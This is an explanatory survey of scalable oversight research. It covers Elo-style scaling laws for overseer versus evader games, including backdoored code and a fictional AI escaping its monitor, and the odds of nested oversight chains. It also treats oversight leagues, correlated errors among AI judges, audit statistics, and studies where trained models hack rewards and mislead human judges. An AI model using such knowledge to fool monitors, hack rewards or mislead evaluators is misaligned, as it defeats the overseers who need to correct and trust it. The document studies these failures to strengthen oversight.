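Chess players have Elo scores, and the difference between two players' scores predicts how often each will win. Engels and colleagues gave every model two such scores. One measures its skill as the overseer, which they call the Guard, and the other its skill as the evader, a player that tries to get past the overseer and that they call Houdini. If the overseer's score is $E_G$ and the evader's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

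$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

When the scores are equal, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 36% of games when it is 100 points behind, 24% when it is 200 behind, and 9.1% when it is 400 behind.

The researchers had the models play each other in both roles and chose the scores that best fitted the observed win rates. Each model gets a single score per role, which averages over its opponents, so the scores don't show when an overseer is good at catching one model and bad at catching another.

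### From general ability to skill at a game

To predict the outcome for models that have not played, one has to know how skill at the game depends on general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by a model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers. They expected the relationship to have three parts. Below some level of ability $g_1$, a model can't play the game properly, so its skill stays flat. Skill then rises in a straight line with slope $\alpha$. Above a level $g_2$, the model already plays as well as anyone can, and its skill is flat again:

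$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \leq g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \geq g_2. \end{cases}$$

The first test used a counting game that has nothing to do with oversight. Two players take turns counting up from 1, saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins. The player who starts can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play the game, and all three parts of the curve appeared. The weakest models often broke the rules, and the strongest had found the winning strategy, after which more ability made no difference.

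The odds of successful oversight depend partly on whether each side's skill levels off at high capability. If the evader's skill has a ceiling and the overseer can become skilled enough to match it, further gains in the evader's capability don't make it more dangerous in that game. If only the overseer's skill has a ceiling, its odds keep falling as the evader improves.

### Four oversight games

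The researchers then tested 14 language models in four games:

| Game | Overseer | Evader | Effect of general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers who discuss and vote | One hidden opponent among them | Helps both sides, the overseers more |
| Debate | A judge who reads the debate | Two debaters assigned opposite answers | Helps the judge, hardly affects the debaters |
| Backdoor Code | A model that inspects a program | A model that adds a hidden flaw to it | Helps both sides, the evader more |
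| Wargames | A monitor in a fictional AI company | The company's AI, which tries to escape | Helps the monitor, hardly affects the AI |

Debate has the most encouraging slopes, because better judges made more correct decisions while better debaters were no more misleading. Engels and colleagues based this game on the set-up in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) and used 20 questions from each of four datasets. Three of the datasets showed a similar pattern, but on the fourth, general ability made little difference to either side.

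In the code game, the evader's line was steep and the overseer's almost flat. Part of the evader's slope reflects ordinary programming skill, so the pattern is not as bad for oversight as it looks. To win, the evader had to write a flaw that worked as intended, which weaker models often failed to do. Among working flaws, those written by stronger models were no more likely to get past a given overseer. The game also had no penalty for false alarms, so an overseer that flagged every program would have won every time.

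An overseer can have a favourable slope and still face poor odds. In Wargames, greater ability helped the overseer but not the AI trying to escape, yet the AI still escaped often because the game favoured it from the start. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend looking for tasks in which the overseer has an advantage at equal ability as well as a steeper slope. They also caution that planning an escape in a story is very different from escaping, and a third language model decided who had won.

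### Chains of overseers

*Nested oversight* tries to bridge a large gap in several smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, until the chain reaches the model that people want to use. Every step has to succeed, so the probability for the whole chain of $n$ steps is

$$P_n = \prod_{j=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H_j - G_j)/400}},$$

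where $G_j$ and $H_j$ are the game scores of the overseer and the evader at step $j$.

Let $\Delta_{\text{gen}}$ be the difference in general ability between the final model and the first overseer, and $\Delta_{\text{dom}}$ the difference between their scores in the game (the *domain gap*). Engels and colleagues divide the general gap into equal steps. If both sides gain one point of game skill for every point of general ability, all the steps have the same odds and the formula becomes

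$$P_n = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta_{\text{dom}} - \Delta_{\text{gen}} + \Delta_{\text{gen}}/n)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

If the general gap and the domain gap are both 400 points, the game favours neither side when the players are equally able. If the general gap is 400 but the domain gap is 0, the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage, which cancels the evader's greater ability.

| Number of steps | Each step, domain gap 400 | Whole chain, domain gap 400 | Each step, domain gap 0 | Whole chain, domain gap 0 |
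|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 5.8% | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 1.7% | 84.9% | 52.0% |

Smaller steps are always easier, but taking more of them adds chances to fail. In an even game, the overseer is the weaker player at every step and its chance of winning never reaches 50%, so adding steps makes the whole chain less likely to succeed. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best in this case. With the head start, two steps are better than one, but four are too many.

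Extra steps therefore help only when the task gives the overseer more than a slight advantage. For a gap of 400 points, two steps have better odds than one under the formula only if the overseer would win at least 73% of games against an equally able evader. When the task overwhelmingly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches $\Delta_{\text{gen}} \ln(10)/400$, or one step for every 174 points.

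The same formula describes what happens as the gap grows in one particular game. Suppose the overseer keeps its 400-point head start at every level of ability:

| General gap | Success with one step | Best number of steps | Success with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50.0% | 2 | 57.7% |
| 800 | 9.1% | 4 | 33.3% |
| 1,200 | 1.0% | 6 | 19.2% |

With a single oversight step, the chance of success soon falls about tenfold for every 400 points added to the capability gap. With the best chain of nested steps, it falls by a little less than half for the same increase. Nesting slows the decline a great deal but doesn't stop it, even in a game that favours the overseer ten to one at equal ability.

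In real games the evader's and overseer's slopes differ, so the odds change from one step of the chain to the next. If the evader's slope is steeper, as in the code game, each step is harder than the one before it. If the overseer's slope is steeper, the steps get easier, and most of the risk is in the early ones. Unequal spacing might therefore work better than equal spacing, so Engels and colleagues regard their success rates as lower bounds on what nesting could achieve within their model.

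### Estimates at a gap of 400 points

The conference version of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates that nested oversight of a model 400 points above the first overseer succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but at 51.7% it is hardly better than flipping a coin between the two answers, which would be right half the time. It is also well short of the standards that Engels and colleagues cite from other industries, such as a limit of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operating a nuclear reactor. A rate per year is not directly comparable with a rate per game, but under the Elo formula, an overseer needs a lead of 1,600 points to fail in only one game out of 10,000.

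The estimates also go beyond the data, because no game in the study had a gap of 400 points. The 14 models' Chatbot Arena scores spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. In the code game, even the strongest evaders did not win significantly more than half of their games against the weakest overseers. The 10.0% estimate for that game must come from extending the evader's steep line past the strongest model tested. The estimate is much too pessimistic if the evader's skill levels off soon after that point, and it may be too optimistic if the overseer's skill levels off first.

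The researchers' online summary goes further and puts the odds near zero in all their games once the gap exceeds about 1,000 points. For Debate, this is hard to reconcile with the flat line for debaters, because if debaters gain nothing from ability, the formula gives a judge the same odds however large the gap becomes.

### Does general ability predict the outcome?

Chatbot Arena scores reflect what people like to read, and Engels and colleagues suspect that this explains some outliers in the counting game. A model can score highly because people like its answers and still be a mediocre overseer. Later experiments suggest that the gap in general ability is a poor predictor of whether a particular overseer will succeed.

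*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired strong debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One copy of the strong model proposed an answer, a second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. The paper compared this setup with *consultancy*, in which the proposer argues for its answer with no critic. The gains below are in macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers.

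| Strong model and judge | Problems the strong model solves | Problems the judge solves | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points, not significant |
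| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | None |

Debate helped in the pairing with the largest gap in solving ability, but not in two pairings with much smaller gaps. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The judges that benefited also checked the critic's claims, while the others tended to summarise them without checking. Where debate helped, judges made fewer of the errors that reward hacking exploits, accepting wrong answers less often by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points.

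These figures measure how much a critic adds, not how often the judge is right, so they don't directly contradict the Elo curves. But they suggest replacing the general score with a more specific measurement before relying on a chain of overseers. Elasky and colleagues propose testing beforehand whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. They warn that five pairings are too few to establish a law. Their critic could agree with a correct answer, so the experiment involved less deliberate deception than the games of Engels and colleagues.

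*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account of the work by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems and concludes that debate helps once the judge is above a threshold of capability. This fits the lower flat part of the curve, where an overseer is too weak to play the game.

Human judges are hard to place on a capability scale made for models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single adviser arguing for one answer did not improve it. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3%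 to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The researchers consider the capability gap between debater and judge to be larger for people than for these two models, yet people gained the most. This may be partly because they had the most room to improve. Even after the debate, they were not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Carro and colleagues used benchmark rankings to establish that the debater was more capable than the AI judges, and they acknowledge that these rankings are a limited measure.

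### Do the steps fail independently?

Multiplying the steps' probabilities assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. In the example with two steps at 76.0% each, this gives a 57.7% chance that both succeed. Dependence between the steps could raise that to 76.0%, if they always failed together, or lower it to 51.9%, if they never did.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that overseers built on the same kind of model as the systems they monitor can inherit those systems' biases and fail together. Shared blind spots weaken a panel of overseers that all check the same output. In a chain, however, shared failures would raise the chance that every step succeeds, as long as the odds at each step stayed the same.

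But those odds might not stay the same. The formula counts each step as a complete success or a complete failure, and after a success it assumes the newly approved model is a fully trustworthy overseer. If that model has a small, unnoticed fault, it may overlook the same fault in its successor. The real odds at later steps would then be worse than the Elo scores imply. A reader commenting on the online summary raises a similar concern, asking whether debate is limited by a model's own alignment and resistance to deception.

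*Minimal Oversight* (2026) simulates a related difficulty in layered systems. When each layer passes corrected work to the next, the corrections make it harder to see how competent the layers are without correction. The paper's measure of this masking rose from 1.77 in the first layer to 2.20 in the fifth. The simulator uses the same assumptions as the formulas it tests, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large it would be in practice.

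### Prompted players and trained players

Engels and colleagues told their models which role to play but did not train them for it. The flat lines for debaters and for the AI in Wargames therefore show that generally stronger models were no better at evading oversight when asked to. The experiments did not test what would happen if a model practised against one overseer for thousands of rounds and was rewarded for each success. Gao and colleagues' experiments with frozen reward models suggest that a model could find errors through such practice that it would miss in a single attempt.

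*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested whether a judge stays accurate when a stronger generator is trained against it on mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The generator was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. When the generator trained alone against the judge, it quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors. When it trained in a debate with a critic, the judge remained accurate throughout training and the generator reached a higher peak accuracy.

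The capability gap between the policy and its judge was the same in both arrangements, so the difference came from the critic. This supports the idea that the design of the game can matter more than the gap. But the critic is also trained for reward, and the paper warns that without constraints on the players, it may learn to exploit the judge instead. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. A slope measured with prompted models leaves out this learning, so it could overestimate the odds of successful oversight when the overseer's verdicts serve as the reward.

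## Can the evaluator be kept ahead by design?

Adding a critic to a debate helps the judge without changing the judge. Another approach is to set up training so that the evaluator always improves at least as fast as the generator. Bricman proposed such a setup, called an *oversight league*, in *Hypothesis Subspace*, a 2022 series of essays on the forum LessWrong. He wrote it at Refine, a research programme hosted by the company Conjecture. He reported no experiments, but he set out what has to be true for the idea to work.

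### Five assumptions

Bricman's case for oversight leagues rests on five assumptions:

1. Nobody will manage to write down human values exactly before very capable AI systems are in use, so any evaluator will only approximate them.
2. A sufficiently capable generator can game any fixed evaluator, and a generator that keeps improving faster than its evaluator will eventually game it too.
3. Human judges cannot improve fast enough to keep up.
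4. A generator can still learn from an evaluator that is slightly ahead of it.
5. Even a small lead for the generator is catastrophic, because the generator can use it to make its advantage permanent while avoiding detection.

If these hold, the evaluator has to be a model that keeps learning, and it must never fall behind.

The claim about fixed evaluators is too strong for tasks with an exact check, since no generator can game a program that checks two proposed factors by multiplying them. It is more plausible when the evaluator has learned an approximation of what people want, the case Bricman has in mind. He argues that a small lead is workable because generative adversarial networks sometimes train well even though one network is always somewhat ahead. Later experiments suggest that the lead can be fairly large. Ma and colleagues' student models kept improving against a discriminator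 that correctly distinguished their outputs from their teacher's about 90% of the time.

### Signals for both sides and signals for one

In an oversight league, each model trains against the newest version of its opponent and against a mixture of older versions. Training against old evaluators rewards the generator for finding weaknesses that have survived many updates, and the evaluator likewise learns to detect tricks that keep coming back. Because these signals help both sides, they can't be relied on to keep the evaluator in front. Bricman therefore reserves three others for the evaluator:

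- *Looking ahead.* The evaluator's update takes into account how the generator would respond over the next few training steps. Unrolled GANs use the same idea to help the generator.
- *Adversarial robustness.* The evaluator trains on examples with small changes chosen to cause the largest possible error.
- *Contrastive dreaming.* A program alters an example freely until the evaluator's score is as high as possible, and the evaluator then learns to reject the result. Doing this to an image classifier's score for "dog" produces a picture that looks like no real dog.

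Contrastive dreaming trains the evaluator on the assumption that whatever maximises its score is bad. This assumption is reasonable for a poor evaluator but becomes less reliable as the evaluator improves. If the evaluator were perfect, the highest-scoring output would be the best one, and the method would teach the evaluator to reject it. Adversarial training has so far given only partial protection, as Tamber and colleagues found with reward models.

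### The league behind AlphaStar

Bricman borrowed the league from AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II. According to the official announcement, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), no earlier AI had entered the highest division of a major esport while playing the full game. As Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain, a program that only plays against itself may cycle through strategies without making progress. Their league contained three kinds of player:

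- *Main agents*, the ones meant for use, trained against themselves and against all past players.
- *Main exploiters* trained to beat the current main agents, whose weaknesses they thereby exposed.
- *League exploiters* trained to find strategies that no player in the league could beat.

The system periodically froze a copy of each player and added it to the league as a permanent opponent. Main exploiters then restarted from their initial parameters, and league exploiters sometimes did too. The league trained three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters over 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

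The league also chose opponents carefully. Agent $A$ met frozen opponent $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_C f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])},$$

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents $C$. The function $f(x) = (1-x)^p$ favours opponents that usually beat the agent, and $f(x) = x(1-x)$ favours those of similar strength. For three invented opponents and $p = 2$, this gives:

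| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Share of games, hardest opponents favoured | Share of games, similar opponents favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 76% | 21% |

Main agents mostly used the first rule, because a rare strategy that beats them every time would barely change an average over all opponents. The second rule puts Bricman's fourth assumption into practice. When a main exploiter won fewer than 20% of its games against the current main agents, it trained partly against their older versions, which it could beat often enough to learn.

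In a simplified version of the game, main agents that trained against themselves and past players, but not exploiters, reached an Elo score of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. An agent that played only against itself scored 1,519, close to the 1,540, but it was more likely to lose to strategies it had once beaten, a weakness its score barely reflected.

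The full AlphaStar system was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. But Vinyals and colleagues note that their anonymous test games did not directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Resistance to repeated exploitation matters more for an evaluator, because it scores a generator's outputs thousands of times during training.

StarCraft's rules determine who won, whatever the players have learned, whereas in an oversight league the evaluator judges the outcome and can be wrong. AlphaStar's variety of strategies also came from human data as well as competition. The players first learned from 971,000 recorded human games, and their training penalised them for moving too far from human play. Vinyals and colleagues considered this human data critical.

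### Three objections

One reader of Bricman's essay objected that many different standards could fit the initial examples, so the race might converge on one that nobody wanted. Suppose the examples are medical summaries approved by doctors. They fit the standard "accurate", but they also fit "contains no error that a doctor would notice in five minutes". Only a correctly labeled summary with a well-hidden error can distinguish the two standards.

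Bricman replied that the generator provides an endless supply of increasingly subtle bad examples, which should rule out more and more of the wrong standards. He was not sure this would be enough. Adversarially trained image generators produce images much closer to real ones than to random noise, which he counted as evidence for his view, but he counted the remaining visible flaws as evidence against it.

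His reply leaves open how the evaluator learns which examples are bad. If it treats everything the generator produces as bad, it is a discriminator and rewards resemblance to the initial examples. If people provide the labels, the league depends on the human judges it was supposed to replace. If the evaluator labels the examples itself, it trains on its own mistakes.

Another reader questioned whether resistance to gaming can be ranked on a single scale. A generator $A$ might game a very strong evaluator yet fail against a trivial one that rejects anything whose source code is identical to $A$'s, even though almost any other generator could fool the trivial one. Bricman agreed that the single scale was probably his most fragile assumption, though he wondered whether league training would ever produce such an evaluator. He had also argued that if intelligence is very general, a model's skills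 will be fairly even and the ranking less ambiguous.

The evidence suggests that an evaluator's lead in one setting may not carry over to another. Engels and colleagues needed separate ratings for general ability and for skill at each oversight game, and the relationship between the two varied from game to game. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, a small verifier could withstand one kind of attack but remain vulnerable to two others. It is therefore safer to define a lead for a particular generator, method of attack and number of attempts.

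The remaining objection is that aligning two interacting systems may be no easier than aligning one. Bricman divided the problem in two. He argued that developers know how to align the generator with the evaluator, because the evaluator is a program they can run as often as training requires. Aligning the evaluator with what people want then relies on the initial good examples and the generator's bad ones.

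But most of the original difficulty remains in the second half. The division makes the problem easier only if judging outputs is easier than producing them, which depends on the task. It also creates a new way to fail, because the two models might settle into a pattern that rewards both and helps nobody. Bricman thought that the game rules this out, since one side's gain is the other's loss and an evaluator that inflates its scores becomes less accurate. This holds only if accuracy is measured against independent labels. Even with correct labels, the single network that played both roles in Singh and colleagues' system could earn more by submitting empty programs, until the researchers changed the rules.

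### Where a lead could come from

More computing power is the simplest advantage to give an evaluator. Song and colleagues found that filtering by a verifier brought larger gains when the verifier had more training compute, and an evaluator can spend longer on each output than the generator spent writing it. But the generator gets many attempts. If an evaluator accepts one wrong answer in 10,000 and the generator writes a million wrong answers during training, the evaluator accepts about 100 of them. If extra computing power reduces its error rate tenfold, it still accepts about 10, and reinforcement learning makes similar answers more common.

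Computing power also has competing uses. Bricman acknowledged that the evaluator in a league would need a lot of resources, but he considered this a negligible loss because each improvement in the evaluator eventually helps the generator improve too. A developer with a very strong evaluator might be tempted to use it as a generator instead. Kirchner and colleagues' result with a verifier as large as its prover suggests that size doesn't guarantee robustness anyway.

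Reference answers give the evaluator information that the generator doesn't have. Unlike an advantage in skill, this advantage doesn't shrink as the generator improves, because comparing a final answer with a correct one remains easy. It disappears on tasks for which nobody has an answer. References can also mislead the evaluator if they are wrong or if the generator reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. An evaluator that learns to depend on references may judge poorly once the generator is in use and no references are available.

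A memory of past attempts makes it harder for a generator to reuse a trick that the evaluator has forgotten. AlphaStar's frozen players serve as this kind of memory, as do the stored answers in several of the language-model systems. Memory takes few resources and seems to help wherever researchers have tested it. But it contains only tricks that a generator has already used and that someone has labelled correctly, so it can't keep the evaluator ahead of new ones.

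When judging a single output, the evaluator benefits from going second, because it can choose its checks after reading the output, and the generator can't tailor the output to them. During training, however, an evaluator that goes second can respond to each exploit only after the generator has found it. It does better to go first, by choosing a rule that holds up against the generator's best response, as in prover-verifier games.

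Looking ahead is an attempt to go first in this sense, but it covers only a few of the generator's training steps and assumes that the simulated generator behaves like the real one. Bricman also recognised that simulating a more capable generator could be dangerous and suggested isolating the simulation.

Finally, the evaluator could have access to the generator's internal computations. Bricman did not consider this access essential, but thought that giving it only to the evaluator might help the evaluator keep its lead. Access might let the evaluator detect deception that does not show in the output, but training the generator against such a detector could teach it to hide deception in its internal computations too.

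### When evaluator and generator make the same mistakes

An evaluator can be more accurate than the generator and still miss most of the generator's errors if the two models tend to be wrong about the same things. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

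Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they shared neither. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated models more accurate than itself.

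Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree simply because both are usually right. Their measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement between the models' answers and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for complete agreement.

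All nine judge models tested by Goel and colleagues gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the effect remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B only 67%, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models gained more when the two were less alike, so differences between models are useful in training as well as in judging.

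The most recent figures come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By a standard formula,

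$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho},$$

Three judges with an average correlation of 0.56 provide about as much independent information as 1.4 judges. Using models from different companies did not solve the problem, because across all six frontier models in the study, errors were about as correlated between companies as among three models from Google.

Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels in the test's answer key, because accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label and appear to share an error. Hossain and colleagues found that random label mistakes had little effect, but they tested this on ten weaker judges, which make many more errors of their own. The frontier models make few errors, so wrong labels could account for a larger share of theirs.

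*Decision models*, a cheaper and faster alternative to language-model judges, do not seem to avoid the problem of shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and that errors stayed correlated with those of each vendor's higher-tier models. The paper tested only two decision models and could not separate shared training from other explanations, such as unstated conventions in the human ratings.

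#### What shared errors do to a lead

Suppose a generator answers two-option questions and is wrong 10% of the time. The evaluator works out its own answer and accepts the generator's if they match. The two non-zero correlations in the table come from Hossain and colleagues, who measured 0.56 between the three frontier judges and 0.07 between frontier judges and much weaker open models. The rest of the table is calculated from these figures.

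| Evaluator's accuracy | Correlation with the generator's errors | Share of wrong answers it accepts | Share of right answers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.07 | 10% | 4% |
| 95% | 0.56 | 42% | 1% |
| 66% | 0.07 | 44% | 33% |

The first three evaluators have the same lead in average accuracy, and 95% of their verdicts are correct. But the one that shares the generator's mistakes accepts eight times as many wrong answers as the independent one. It accepts nearly as large a share of them as the last evaluator, which gets a third of the questions wrong. It also rejects hardly any right answers, so users would have little reason to complain.

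Training makes the overlap worse. If training removed every error that the third evaluator rejects, the generator would still be wrong on about 4% of questions, and the evaluator would approve all of those wrong answers.

A weaker model that makes different errors might therefore be a useful addition to a strong evaluator but a poor replacement for it. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to the six frontier ones, the amount of independent information doubled and the majority vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three-company panel reached 93.3%, so greater independence did not make up for lower accuracy. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring both independence and accuracy on a small set of examples with trusted labels. For an overseer, the most relevant figure from such a set is the share of errors it catches from the particular generator it oversees.

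### Can an evaluator regain a lost lead?

Bricman's fifth assumption is that the evaluator gets no second chance. But developers save copies of their models during training, so they can stop and return to an earlier version. Bricman himself suggested that an evaluator might call for going back a few epochs. He noted that this raises the question of *corrigibility*, whether an AI system allows people to correct it. He also doubted that an evaluator could catch up unaided, because it does not plan ahead or act on its own as a generator might.

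In experiments, evaluators have recovered from setbacks. The discriminators in *Right in the Right Way* and in Ma and colleagues' work recovered during training. Kirchner and colleagues retrained their verifiers after each defeat, and the retrained verifiers usually took longer to fool. None of these generators was trying to make its advantage permanent, and each evaluator had labels that the generator could not influence. Without such labels, even a weak generator can cause lasting damage unintentionally, as when models trained on their own majority votes became confident in shared errors.

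Returning to a saved copy also does little good if both models are restored and repeat the same race. It is more useful to reset the generator and keep its exploits as training data for the evaluator. AlphaStar's league and Kirchner and colleagues' game routinely did something similar, restarting models but keeping old players or old solutions. The developer loses the generator's progress since the saved copy, but gains training data for the next evaluator each time the current one falls behind.

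All of this depends on someone noticing when the generator gets ahead of the evaluator, and the evaluator's own score may give no warning, as in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. Regular checks against outside labels limit how long the problem can go unnoticed. If a developer checks every 1,000 steps and finds a problem at step 5,000, the copy of the model from step 4,000 may be safe, but only if the check at that step could have caught the same problem.

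Irreversibility therefore depends on the whole set-up, especially on what the generator can do before anyone notices a problem. If a generator only writes answers to mathematics problems, the developer can fix any problem it causes by deleting it. A generator that can send messages, change software or influence its successor's training data may have effects that remain after the developer restores an earlier copy.

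## Can people still tell whether the overseer is right?

On tasks without an answer key, only a person, or a model whose verdicts a person has good reason to trust, can tell when the evaluator has fallen behind. People label the outputs the evaluator learns from and write the standard that labellers and AI judges use to decide what a good answer is. Later they audit the evaluator by judging a sample of outputs themselves, and they decide when to stop training.

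Later checks can miss a gap in the standard. Suppose the standard for medical summaries doesn't mention drug interactions. The labellers ignore them, the evaluator learns to ignore them, and auditors who follow the same standard confirm the evaluator's verdicts.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person as *in* the loop when they approve each decision, *on* the loop when they watch for exceptions, and *over* the loop when they set objectives and review overall performance. A training run can produce millions of outputs, too many for people to approve one by one, so they have to rely on alarms and samples.

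### What a clean audit proves

Suppose auditors draw $n$ outputs at random from those the evaluator accepted, and find nothing wrong. If a share $p$ of the accepted outputs is bad and the auditors never make mistakes, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

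The last column below assumes four minutes per check. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), court staff typically spend about that long on a case in which the defendant has not responded.

| Checks, all clean | Upper bound on bad outputs | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2,000 hours |

Lowering the bound on the error rate tenfold takes ten times as many checks. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), about 80 active raters checking the accuracy of factual claims together supplied an average of 185 hours of work in three days. At that pace, 30,000 checks would take them about a month. A single error among the 30,000 would raise the bound to 0.016%, and getting it back to 0.01% would take about 47,000 checks in total.

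Even the strictest bound in the table allows 1,000 bad outputs among 10 million. It also applies only to the generator and the prompts that produced the sample, so further training requires a new audit.

### When auditors miss the same faults

Real auditors overlook some bad outputs. If they miss a share $m$ of them, a clean audit limits only the errors they would have caught, and the bound becomes

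$$p \approx \frac{3}{n(1-m)}.$$

With $m = 30\%$, 300 clean checks give a bound of 1.4% instead of 1%. More checks can make up for this modest loss, as long as $m$ is known and stays the same.

Training can raise $m$. Suppose 5% of the answers an evaluator accepts are bad, and auditors catch 70% of the bad ones. In 300 checks they find about ten. The developer adds these to the evaluator's training data, and the generator stops making errors of that kind. The errors that auditors miss still earn a full reward, so the generator may make them more often, until 5% of the accepted answers are bad again. By then $m$ has risen from 30% to 100%. An audit of 300 answers finds no errors, and neither does an audit of 30,000, which seems to prove an error rate below 0.01%. The true rate is 500 times higher, and more checks by the same auditors would not reveal it.

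This can happen even if the generator has no information about the auditors, as long as the evaluator learned from people with blind spots similar to theirs.

Developers can estimate $m$ by slipping outputs with known errors into the sample and counting how many the auditors catch. The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the ones the generator has learned to make.

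### Human judges after the generator has trained

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how $m$ changes. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a reward model.) They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

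The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

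| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after | All judgements that were wrong, before | All judgements that were wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

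People approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more correct than before. In the first row, readers ended up doing worse than chance. They also became more confident, and approved more wrong arguments with 100% certainty.

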